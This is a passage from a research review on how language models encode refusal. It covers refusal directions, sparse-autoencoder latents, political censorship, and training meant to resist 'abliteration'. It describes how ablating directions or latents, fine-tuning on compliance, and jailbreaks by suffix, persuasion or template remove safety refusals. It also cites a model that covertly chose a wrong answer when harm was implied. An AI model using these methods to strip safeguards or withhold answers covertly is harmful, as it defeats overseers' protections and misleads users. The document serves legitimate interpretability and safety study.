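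Their experiment with rewritten prompts addresses the question more directly, because it changes the reason for refusing but keeps the subject the same. The table shows how many of 50 harmful prompts led Gemma to refuse for the target reason, without steering and with steering along a direction built from the rewritten prompts.

| Original prompts | Rewritten to invite | Without steering | With steering |
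|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal for lack of ability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety | Request for missing details | 14 | 11 |
| Safety | Refusal of an unsupported medium | 6 | 5 |
| Missing details | Safety refusal | 26 | 33 |
| Lack of ability | Safety refusal | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported medium | Safety refusal | 26 | 30 |

Only the first change is large. The three increases in safety refusals are between four and seven prompts out of 50, which could be due to chance. The comparison also lacks the most useful baseline, steering with the direction from the original prompts. The experiment shows that the reason for refusing can affect a direction when the subject stays the same, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the eleven directions is explained by the reason for refusing.

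Neither test fully controls for differences between datasets. All four non-safety categories come from one dataset, CoCoNot, whose prompts may share a style or format. CoCoNot also supplies one of the seven safety categories, and that category clusters with the other six, so the dataset cannot fully explain the apparent gap between safety and non-safety refusals. But its direction is the closest of the seven safety directions to every non-safety direction, with cosine similarities from 0.55 to 0.72. In all three models, it also kept the most refusals of any safety category after the safety direction was removed. The dataset therefore probably explains some of the gap.

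### Directions that change the wording

When Joad and colleagues steered with non-safety directions, the model gave different reasons for declining harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried the reverse in Gemma 2 9B. They added a direction computed from harmful requests while asking the model about itself, such as what its system prompt is. Gemma usually declines or avoids these questions anyway, so the researchers could study how the wording changed while the decision to refuse stayed much the same.

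Adding the harm direction raised the rate of words and phrases associated with safety refusals from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. Gemma still refused more than 80 per cent of the time, but it now described the questions as requests for harmful information instead of talking about being a language model. All ten test prompts scored at least 3.8, so a few extreme replies do not account for the average. But part of the increase is a shift towards a stock formula, because the researchers counted phrases such as "I cannot provide" as safety language.

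The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. When the researchers added a direction for questions about the model to harmful requests, phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.22 for a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the harm direction again increased safety language, from 1.72 to 6.37, but the reverse experiment had little effect.

Khindkar and Povarova also looked for separate components behind the two kinds of refusal. They used linear classifiers to find one direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones and another that separates questions about the model from ordinary ones, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The classifiers' success means little, because with ten prompts of each kind and 3,584 entries in each activation, a linear classifier could separate almost any labelling of the prompts. The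 harm classifier's direction had a similarity of only 0.68 with the difference in means computed from the same prompts, which shows how much a direction can depend on the method used to find it.

Their more informative experiment removed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Removing the features linked to harmful requests lowered refusal of those requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusal of questions about the model at 100 per cent. When the features linked to questions about the model were removed, refusal of those questions fell to 35 per cent, while the model still refused 95 per cent of harmful requests. Much of the drop to 35 per cent came from the model deflecting questions instead of openly refusing them.

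The researchers take this as evidence for two separate circuits, partly because the effects appeared at different depths. Removing harm features had almost no effect at layer 9 but reduced refusal of harmful requests at layers 20 and 31. But at layer 31, it also affected responses to questions about the model, as would be expected if two kinds of recognition feed into one shared process that produces the refusal. The experiment used 10 to 20 prompts per test and covered three of the model's 42 layers, which is too little to settle whether the circuits are separate or share this process.

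### Safety refusals on their own

The case for a single direction is stronger when researchers test only safety refusals. Ablating one direction ended nearly all safety refusals in Gemma, and Wang and colleagues estimated that they have a dimension of one in two other models. Maskey and colleagues argue that in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests share one direction whatever the task, while over-refusals have a different direction for each task.

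The over-refusal direction, averaged over tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the safety direction. Both directions were computed by subtracting the same set of answered harmless prompts, so two unrelated sets of refused prompts might show as much overlap. Ablating the safety direction reduced safety refusals more than over-refusals. Steering that accounted for the task eliminated over-refusal and preserved more of the safety refusals. Ablating the usual safety direction is therefore a poor way to stop a model from refusing harmless translations.

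The harmful requests were all direct instructions or requests to rephrase harmful text, so safety refusals had fewer chances to vary by task. The same limitation applies to the count of components. The model also still refused 20 per cent of harmful requests after the intervention, so the evidence for one shared direction is incomplete even in this model.

Winninger's tests on Qwen3 8B suggest that the result does not extend to every model. Joad and colleagues also found that directions differ within the safety cluster, where those for XSTest and inappropriate topics have a cosine similarity of only 0.39. One direction may be enough to end most safety refusals in some models, even when the activations for different safety topics vary in several ways.

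### Refusals on political topics

Some models also decline political questions because of their developers' policies, even when the answer would not help anyone cause harm. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) studied this in three Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers measured how often the models refused and how often they skipped the reasoning on 513 harmful prompts and 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to.

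| Model size | Harmful: refused | Harmful: skipped reasoning | Political: refused | Political: skipped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.6% | 2.0% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 5.1% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| 32 billion | 25.7% | 2.9% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

All three models refused political prompts more often than harmful ones. The gap may partly reflect how the prompts were chosen, because one of the two political datasets contains prompts selected because an earlier Qwen model had refused them. The two kinds of refusal also tended to differ in whether the model reasoned first. The models skipped the reasoning in at least 95 per cent of their refusals of political prompts, but in fewer than 20 per cent of their refusals of harmful ones.

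Cyberey and Evans computed a direction for skipping reasoning, weighting each prompt's activation by how likely the model was to end its reasoning immediately. In the 7-billion-parameter model, political prompts had the largest average component along this direction, followed by harmful prompts and then harmless ones. Steering against the direction made the model more likely to reason. In the researchers' examples, the model then discussed subjects it had previously declined or evaded, including the Tiananmen Square protests.

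*Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that adding vectors to the activations of Qwen3-Next-80B can also remove its refusals on political topics or make it refuse those topics altogether. This does not show that political and safety refusals share a direction. If political refusals remained after a safety direction was ablated, that would show that the ablation removes only some kinds of refusal, but Cyberey and Evans did not test this.

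Counting refusals also misses part of the behaviour. On a further 33 to 44 per cent of the political prompts, depending on the model, the DeepSeek-trained models skipped the reasoning but used no refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often followed the Chinese government's position, particularly on sovereignty. Such a model could therefore still give the official answer after an intervention stopped it from refusing political questions.

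## Evidence from internal features

Adding or removing a direction treats it as a single unit, although it may combine several signals. Adding any of the eleven directions that Joad and colleagues computed raised refusal, but ablating them eliminated very different shares of refusals. To explain results like this, several groups have broken activations into smaller parts and looked for those that respond to the request and those that produce the refusal. Most of these groups use sparse autoencoders, as Khindkar and Povarova did.

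### How a sparse autoencoder breaks up an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. It rewrites each activation x as a weighted sum of learned directions, plus a constant vector b and an error ε:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ + b + ε

Each latent j has a fixed direction dⱼ and an activity zⱼ, which is zero or positive and varies between activations. Training pushes the SAE to keep the error small while using few latents at a time. The SAEs that Joad and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B have 16,384 latents, for activations with 3,584 entries, and only a small fraction are active at once. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable thing, such as a mention of weapons or an apology.

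To ablate a latent, a researcher subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the activation. Unlike ablating a direction, this leaves in place whatever other latents contribute along dⱼ. If a latent is zero on a prompt, ablating it there changes nothing.

How an activation breaks down into latents depends on the SAE as well as the model. For example, an SAE with latents along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) rewrites the activation (2.2, 1.6) as 1 times the first latent plus 2 times the second. Another SAE, with latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), rewrites it as 2.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. Both breakdowns are exact and use two latents. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30 per cent of their latents. The number of latents involved in refusal therefore depends partly on the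 SAE.

An SAE can also miss part of the refusal signal, because no latent represents what is in the error term ε. When Prakash and colleagues ablate latents, they keep the error in the activation. In the ablations that Joad and colleagues describe, the SAE's output replaces the whole activation. This removes the error along with the chosen latents, and removing either could change the reply.

The labels that researchers give to latents are often unreliable. A language model usually writes the label after reading the text that activates the latent most. Prakash and colleagues labelled latents by the categories of harmful prompt that activated them, then asked three people to choose categories from the written explanations and examples. The two sets of labels agreed only 13.42 per cent of the time. Joad and colleagues found that the label can change with the prompts used to write it. For one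 latent, all their data produced a label about missing attachments, requests about crime produced one about malware and the exposure of private information, and unsupported requests produced one about translating attached media.

Few models have public SAEs. Joad and colleagues found none for their Qwen model, so their feature results cover only Gemma and Llama. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied chat models with SAEs that others had trained on the base models, the versions before chat training. Earlier work had found that such SAEs usually work on chat models too, and their own check supported this. But such an SAE may have no latent for something the model learned only in chat training, which may include much of its refusal behaviour.

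### Recognising harm and refusing

To refuse on safety grounds, a model has to detect that a request is harmful and then decline it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these two steps apart without SAEs. They did this by recording activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the request and at the last of the template markers that follow it.

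The models refused less often when the prompt lacked the markers that normally follow the request. Llama 3 refused 96 per cent of harmful requests with the markers and 58.9 per cent without them. The other two models' refusal rates fell from 98 per cent or more to between 81 and 86 per cent. This suggested that the models had encoded the request by the time they reached its last token but formed much of the refusal afterwards.

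To separate harmfulness from refusal, the main comparison used harmful prompts that the model had answered and harmless prompts that it had refused. For each position and layer, the researchers computed the average activation of refused harmful prompts and of answered harmless ones, then used cosine similarity to check which average each test group was closer to. At the end of the request, the answered harmful prompts were closer to the harmful average and the refused harmless prompts were closer to the harmless one. At the last marker this reversed, and each group was closer to the average for prompts that had received the same type of reply. In Llama 2, the reversal appeared only in later layers.

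Differences in topic or wording cannot easily explain this reversal, because the prompts were the same at both positions. But the result holds for the average of each group, and individual prompts varied. The result also doesn't show that the model uses either signal.

The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, both as differences in means, and steered the models with each. Both directions made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, with the highest refusal rates being 94 per cent for the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, though directions taken from different token positions might differ anyway.

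A second experiment separated the directions better by making "No" the correct answer for a harmless request. After each request, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When they steered harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, Qwen2 increasingly changed its answer to "Certainly", but it kept answering "No" when they steered along the refusal direction. For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while steering against the refusal direction did not. The other models gave similar results.

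The harmfulness direction therefore can't be a general push towards declining or agreeing, since it leads to a refusal in one task and to "Certainly" in the other. The refusal direction is harder to interpret because it favours "No", which is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that suits a refusal. The test therefore cannot show that this direction leaves the model's assessment of harmless requests intact. The harmful requests are better evidence, because the model still answered "Certainly" when it was pushed against refusal.

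These results suggest another explanation for why Gemma described harmless subjects as dangerous when Arditi and colleagues induced it to refuse. The added direction may have started a refusal that the model then had to explain, rather than making the model mistake the requests for harmful ones.

Two other groups found a similar division. According to Joad and colleagues, Zhang and Sun (2026) split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. Yeo and colleagues looked for the division among SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they found a small set of latents close to the refusal direction that affected the first word of the reply. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets. Suppressing these shared latents prevented far more refusals than suppressing the latents specific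 to a category, even on requests from that category.

The group concluded that the common latents produce refusal and that the specific ones represent kinds of harm. To test whether one set drives the other, they suppressed the harm latents. This lowered the activity of the refusal latents, measured at the closing template markers, by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Suppressing a random set a hundred times larger lowered it by 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama. The harm latents therefore drive the refusal latents in part, but about half the activity remained and must have come from other sources.

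The evidence does not fully support the group's names for these sets. A latent for harmful requests in general would also appear in all seven sets, so some of the common latents may detect harm without producing refusal. Because the search began with latents close to the refusal direction, it would have missed any harm latents that point in other directions.

### When refusal ends but recognition remains

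If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model could stop refusing and still represent a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues used a harmfulness score to measure how often this happens. The score compares the activation at a request's last token with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The table covers only prompts that the model handled wrongly and gives the percentage that the score classified correctly.

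| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by adversarial suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Jailbreak by persuasion | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Jailbreak by prompt template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Harmful, answered without a jailbreak | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Harmless, refused | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |

When models complied with harmful requests that carried adversarial suffixes, the harmfulness score usually still classified the requests as harmful. Persuasion often changed the score as well as the response. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the score also misclassified more than 40 per cent of the harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak, so the models may have answered some of these requests because they did not represent them as harmful. Some of the error could come from the threshold, which the researchers set at zero without tuning.

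Yeo and colleagues found that rewording harmful prompts to look harmless affected Llama and Gemma differently. Compared with plainly worded versions, successful jailbreaks lowered the activity of Llama's refusal latents by 40 per cent and of its harm latents by only 10 per cent. In Gemma the figures were 73 and 49 per cent, so the rewording weakened its recognition of harm as well.

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing its recognition that they are harmful. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score hardly changed. They report similar results for the refusal representation. A model can therefore stop refusing even if it keeps its internal refusal signal, presumably because later computations no longer respond to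 the signal in the same way.

Recognising a harmful request does not by itself protect anyone if the model then answers it, but a monitor that reads the harmfulness score could still flag such requests. On persuasion jailbreaks, this monitor did much better than Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, which caught at most 17.8 per cent of them.

Recognising harm can also affect a model's answer without causing a refusal. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a model that answered a multiple-choice question correctly, but chose a wrong option when a preceding statement suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. A judge that looks only for refusals would count both replies as compliance. A model that still recognises harm after an intervention ends its open refusals might withhold information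 in this way, and the refusal rate would not reveal it.

### Latents shared by all kinds of refusal

The split between harmfulness and refusal concerns safety refusals. To find out what these have in common with refusals of unclear, impossible or humanising requests, Joad and colleagues compared the latents behind all eleven of their categories. They looked at the token just before the reply. For each latent j, they computed the share of refused prompts on which it was active, minus the share of answered harmless prompts on which it was active:

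Δⱼ = share active on refused prompts − share active on answered prompts

They ranked the latents in each category by this difference, kept the top 1,000 of the 16,384 and counted how many appeared in all eleven lists. They report 878, 893 and 882 shared latents at the three layers of Gemma they studied. They describe the shared latents as a core that every kind of refusal uses, with a tail of latents specific to some categories.

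These counts conflict with the paper's own tables of overlaps between pairs of categories. At the layer where the paper reports 893 latents shared by all eleven lists, the lists for XSTest and for CoCoNot's safety category have only 767 in common. Any latent shared by all eleven lists must also be shared by those two, so the core has at most 767 latents at that layer. By the same reasoning, it has at most 787 at the first layer and 731 at the third.

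This overlap is still far larger than chance would give, since two random lists of 1,000 would share about 61 latents. But the method may inflate it. Ten of the eleven categories use the same pool of harmless prompts, so a latent that is rarely active on those prompts has an advantage in all ten lists. A list of 1,000 is also long when few latents are active on any one prompt. If only a few hundred latents have a positive difference in some category, latents with a difference of zero must fill the rest of the list. Breaking ties in a fixed order could then add many of the same irrelevant latents to every such list.

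Looking only at the top of each ranking avoids most of this problem. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the ten highest-ranked latents in several sets of prompts. They list seven latents that recur across all the sets and thirteen that appear only in particular ones. For example, the latents specific to hate speech concern harassment and threats, and those specific to unsupported requests concern images, audio and translation. The shared core is much smaller here, and the specific latents make up a larger share of the list.

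Some shared latents may receive different labels in different datasets because they signal a coming refusal, whatever the reason. Such a latent would be active on harmful prompts in one dataset and on unsupported requests in another, and a language model that saw only one dataset would label it by the subject of those prompts. These latents could therefore have a single meaning, related to the reply rather than the request.

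Joad and colleagues also rebuilt each category's direction from its latents. For each prompt, they added up the contributions zⱼdⱼ of the top-ranked latents and compared the sum with the measured direction. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.849 for CoCoNot's safety category to 0.971 for humanising requests. The latents therefore account for most of each direction, but because the comparison used each category's own latents, it does not by itself show that categories share them.

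Steering with the average direction of a few top-ranked latents again raised refusal. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused 71 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts and 65 to 100 per cent of harmless ones, depending on the category, whereas random latents had a much weaker effect. The results for Llama were less consistent. With latents from the crime category, Llama refused 98 per cent of harmless prompts but only 59 per cent of harmful ones, which is hard to explain if steering only raises a general tendency to refuse.

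### How a shared core could explain the steering results

A simple model shows how a shared core could give many directions but one control. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a common part c and a part of its own:

rₖ = c + sₖ

Suppose also that c and all the sₖ are perpendicular to one another and have length one. Any two of the directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, close to the values measured in Gemma. If later layers produce a refusal whenever the component along c is large enough, adding any of the directions raises refusal, because each one contains c. Adding a direction also adds its sₖ, which can change the reason the model gives for refusing.

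Ablation behaves differently. Suppose a prompt from the second category sits at c + s₂, and a researcher ablates the direction of the first category, c + s₁. The prompt moves to

½c + s₂ − ½s₁

Half of the common part remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. If the researcher instead averages all eleven directions, the common part keeps its full length, while the separate parts largely cancel and leave a vector of length about 0.3. Ablating this average completely removes the common part from a prompt in any of the eleven categories. In this simple model, a direction averaged over many categories works well even though most of the individual directions do not.

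Some results in Gemma do not fit this explanatory model. Each category's direction should end refusals in its own category, but the directions from non-safety categories ended almost none. Mixing the categories should also work reliably, but the mixed directions varied greatly from sample to sample. In addition, c may come partly from the harmless average that most of the directions share rather than from refusal. A stricter test would ablate only the shared latents and measure whether refusals of every kind end.

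Shared latents may also have more to do with the wording of refusals than with the decision to refuse. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks down a small model's refusal direction with an SAE that uses 50 of its 32,768 latents for each activation. The latents that best separated 147 refusals from 402 wrong answers were features of style, including hedging, official-sounding deference, polite phrasing, the first person and apology. Only one of them produces the refusal's opening word, on which the direction's causal effect depends. The rankings are correlational, but they show how a direction could consist mostly of style and still control refusal through one small part.

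### Latents that become active after an ablation

All of these comparisons describe latents that are active in an unaltered model. Prakash and colleagues found others that become active only after an ablation. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 861 harmful prompts, searching for small sets of latents that turn a refusal into a harmful answer when ablated together. The sets contained 2,538 different latents in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Ablating them produced harmful answers to 33 per cent of the prompts in Gemma and 70 per cent in Llama. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active latents, which changed the result for five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

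The researchers found that 1,656 of these latents in Gemma and 77 in Llama were inactive, with a value of zero, on the prompts concerned. Leaving the inactive latents out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts with harmful answers from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama, even though ablating a latent that is already at zero should have no effect.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active latents turns on the inactive ones, which then help preserve the refusal. They call these "hydra" features, after earlier work on language models in which one component took over when researchers disabled another. A model with such backups can keep refusing after an intervention removes every refusal signal that was detectable beforehand.

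It is less clear that training produced these latents as backups for refusal. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on template tokens, and about 97 per cent of those did so on the marker that opens the text. A latent's activity on this marker cannot be a response to the harmful request, because the marker comes before the request and a token's activation in these models depends only on that token and earlier ones. Ablating many latents may instead change the marker's activation in a way that affects later tokens. Yeo and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, excluded this marker from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative.

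The silent latents can still affect refusal. When the researchers raised their activity on the opening marker in Gemma, the model described harmless subjects as harmful, and at higher levels it refused to discuss them. In Llama, the same test produced only a stray "no" here and there. The evidence for backups that act specifically on refusal is therefore stronger in Gemma, where the latents became active on a wider range of tokens.

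The researchers then searched for latents that interact with the first set. In Llama, ablating only the newly found latents turned 330 of 372 refusals into harmful answers. It also switched off an average of 12 per cent of the active latents in the first set and lowered the activity of the others by 81 per cent. The two sets are therefore closely linked and would fail a test like representational independence. In Gemma, ablating only the new latents changed 3 per cent of refusals. The structure evidently differs between the two models, although their SAEs also differ, which could account for some of the contrast.

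### Why backups make the count change

Backups affect how many directions a researcher finds, as an imaginary model with two signals shows. A harmful prompt sets the first signal, a, to 2, and a harmless prompt sets it to 0. A later layer computes a second signal, b, which makes up any shortfall in a:

b = 2 − a on harmful prompts, and b = 0 on harmless ones

The model refuses when a + b is greater than 1. The table shows what happens to a harmful prompt.

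| Intervention | a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | Refused |
| Ablate b | 2 | 0 | Refused |
| Ablate a | 0 | 2 | Refused |
| Ablate a and b | 0 | 0 | Answered |

Before any intervention, harmful and harmless prompts differ only along direction a, so a difference in means, a classifier or a principal component analysis would find only that direction. Ablating b alone has no effect, so b also appears irrelevant in experiments. The prompts differ along b only after a is ablated. The model initially has one active refusal direction, but both a and b must be removed to stop it from refusing.

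Winninger's results for Qwen3 8B resemble this example in that the later directions mattered mainly in combination with the first. But his method found all the directions in the unaltered model, so the later ones cannot have been completely inactive, as b is. They may have been weakly active signals that became important once the first was removed, or they may have carried parts of the same signal.

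Backups are easier to notice with an SAE than with a set of directions, because a latent at zero is inactive. But ablation also produces activations unlike those the SAE was trained on. Some latents may then become active because the SAE describes unusual activations poorly, even if nothing new has become active in the model itself. Ablating the newly active latents changed the replies, which is evidence against this being the full explanation.

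### Tracing a refusal through the model

Ablation shows which parts matter but not how one affects another. An early work on this question, the forum post *Refusal mechanisms*, identifies six attention heads in Llama 2 7B that contribute strongly to refusal. These heads write a signal on harmful instructions but not on harmless ones, and each head's contribution yields its own refusal direction. Since all the heads add to the same residual stream, several directions can contribute to a single result.

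*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied a more detailed method, circuit tracing, to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Circuit tracing breaks a model's computation into features similar to SAE latents and estimates how strongly each feature activates others. The result is an attribution graph that links one token of the reply back to the features and words that led to it.

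One graph shows how a model came to begin a refusal with "I" after a prompt spelled out a weapon's name letter by letter. Features that respond to the letters combine into a representation of the word, which activates a group of features about that weapon and weapons in general. These activate a second group, connected with harmful requests and refusals, which makes the opening "I" more likely. The graphs for a direct request and for a partly successful jailbreak look similar on the surface.

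This sequence fits a many-to-one structure, in which separate features detect different kinds of harm and pass their signals to a shared stage that starts the refusal. But the three cases all concern the same kind of weapon, so they show only one route into that stage. The latents that Yeo and colleagues found in all seven categories of harm are better evidence for several routes. Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do.

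The graph is weaker evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate, because the second group contains features of both kinds. An attribution graph also covers only one token of one reply, and other features that are inactive in that case may be able to substitute for the ones that look important. Prakash and colleagues say the study did not find a definitive explanation of refusal.

Non-safety refusals are the main gap in this account. Like safety refusals, they often begin with "I", so the two kinds could share the last step before the reply even if all the earlier steps differ. In that case, ablating a safety direction in the earlier steps would leave non-safety refusals intact, as happened with many of them in Gemma, and only an intervention at the shared step would stop both kinds. The latents that Joad and colleagues found across their categories are consistent with such a step,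 but nobody in these studies has traced an unclear or impossible request through to its refusal.

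## How training, reasoning and language change the picture

Most of the experiments so far varied the prompts or the intervention on a finished chat model. Other studies repeat the same measurements before and after a change in training, with and without written reasoning, or on the same requests in different languages. They help show where a refusal direction comes from and when ablating it stops working, although few change only one thing at a time.

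### Refusal in base models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which have had no chat training, and to their chat versions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. The base models refused 48 per cent of the requests on average and the chat models 90 per cent. Both refused about 3 per cent of harmless requests.

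The team then computed a difference-in-means direction in each base model and its chat version, and applied both to the base model. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding these directions raised refusal of harmful requests above 88 per cent, and ablating them removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues infer that chat training reinforced a mechanism these two models already had.

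LLaMA 1 7B did not fit this pattern. It refused about half the harmful requests, and ablating its refusal direction did not stop the refusals. Adding that direction often produced non-safety refusals, such as claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. In its chat version, Vicuna 7B, ablating the chat model's direction worked, but ablating the base model's did not. Chat training seems to have added or replaced part of the refusal mechanism here.

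The three models differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. LLaMA 1's training data predates the release of ChatGPT, while the data for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 could include ChatGPT's refusals. A reader of *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that neither of these two newer models learned from unfiltered web text. Both may therefore have learned to refuse from a chat model's output, before any chat training of their own. LLaMA 1 is also less capable, and sometimes just repeated the request.

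A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. According to the comments on the post, Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant. A base model predicts what the assistant in the text would say, and text about assistants often shows them declining requests.

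### What further safety training adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, before and after extra safety training to refuse jailbreaks. The model's average harmfulness score on jailbreak prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

For each layer, they looked for the linear map that best predicts the new activation x' from the old activation x:

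x' ≈ Wx + b

If W is the identity matrix I, training has shifted every prompt's activation by the same vector b. Any change that depends on the prompt appears in W − I, which Pan and colleagues split into perpendicular components, ordered by size. For example, if training makes the model add a vector r in proportion to an activation's component along h, then W − I = r hᵀ, which has a single component. They take h as its direction, so their directions describe what the learned change responds to, which may differ from what the model adds to the residual stream.

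When training used examples of good replies, one component was enough to describe the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of components needed peaked around the twentieth layer and returned to one at the last. When training used pairs of better and worse replies, the number was still rising at the last layer.

The largest component predicted refusal well in the later layers, and ablating it in one of those layers removed the trained model's ability to refuse. Some of the smaller components responded to typical features of jailbreaks, such as a hypothetical setting or a mention of ChatGPT. Ablating one of these stopped the model from refusing prompts from one jailbreak method, which typically sets an imaginary scene and asks for a cheerful opening, but the model still refused the other kinds of jailbreak. This ablation therefore removed only some safety refusals, and which ones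 depended on the form of the request rather than its subject.

These smaller directions may reflect the training data more than refusal. Pan and colleagues built the harmful half of the data from a handful of jailbreak methods, and a model can learn to recognise each method by its wording. They suspect such spurious correlations too. Training on 80 examples of each method cut the success rate of the imaginary-scene method from 82 to 12 per cent. Jailbreaks reworded to avoid the telltale words still succeeded 42 per cent of the time, even though the training included 80 examples of those as well.

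The team also suppressed most of the smaller components together, and refusal fell. They conclude that these components help produce the refusal signal. But along the largest component, the intervention moved activations away from those of harmless prompts, whereas a successful jailbreak should move them closer. The model may have refused less because its activations had become abnormal.

These results don't give the total number of refusal directions in the model. The starting model already refused plainly harmful requests, and W − I captures only what the extra training changed.

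### Training that resists ablation

If most refusals open with the same few phrases, the model may come to depend on a single strong signal for those phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to prevent this by training models on longer refusals, in which the model gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request, and then explains why. The training set had 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary helpful replies. The table shows the models' results on 550 harmful questions, with the share of coherent replies in the last column.

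| Model | Refusals in training | Refused before ablation | Refused after ablation | Coherent after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Standard | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Extended | 100.0% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Standard | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Extended | 100.0% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Standard | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Extended | 100.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

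The effect is large, and a second judge gave similar rates for the treated models. But both judges classify replies by whether they are safe, so they would count a harmless overview as a refusal even if it never refuses. They could also count nonsensical replies as refusals, although there were too few of these to explain the result.

It is less clear that the length of the refusals made the difference, because the treated models were also trained on thousands more examples of refusal than the untreated ones. A fair control would be a third model trained on the same harmful prompts with short refusals. Labunets's result on varied openings makes the explanation plausible, but it came from a different model.

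Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that their training spread refusal over several dimensions, but they removed only one direction at a time, so they don't know whether removing two or three would have been enough. As further evidence, they report that ablation reduced the distance between the average activations of harmful and benign prompts less in the treated models. In Llama 2, the distance fell from 74.6 to 61.0 with extended-refusal training and from 112.0 to 83.3 without it. The remaining distance can't be what keeps the treated model refusing, because it was larger in the untreated model, which refused only 20.7 per cent of the questions after ablation, while the treated model refused 92.7 per cent.

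Another possible explanation is the position of the refusal within the reply. A standard refusal starts with the first word, so the activations just before the reply have to contain the refusal signal. An extended refusal starts with a neutral overview, and the model need not produce "I'm sorry" until several sentences later. A direction computed from the prompt may miss the refusal signal at that later point, even if that signal also lies along a single direction.

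Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied adversarial training, which disturbs a model in the most damaging way while it learns, so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. One version disturbs the input token embeddings. Another version, latent adversarial training, disturbs the residual stream. The team applied each version to Llama 2 7B and ablated directions computed from three models in turn. They report refusal rates only after ablation.

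| Model tested | Its own direction ablated | Standard model's direction ablated | Latent-trained model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent-trained | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When each model's own direction was ablated, the embedding-trained model refused almost twice as often as the standard one. But ablating the latent-trained model's direction from the embedding-trained model cut its refusal rate to 13.7 per cent. Removing one direction was therefore enough to end most of its refusals, but the usual procedure had failed to find a good one. Embedding training had made refusal more robust to the test without spreading it over more directions. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried many directions from each treated model but do not report trying one from another model.

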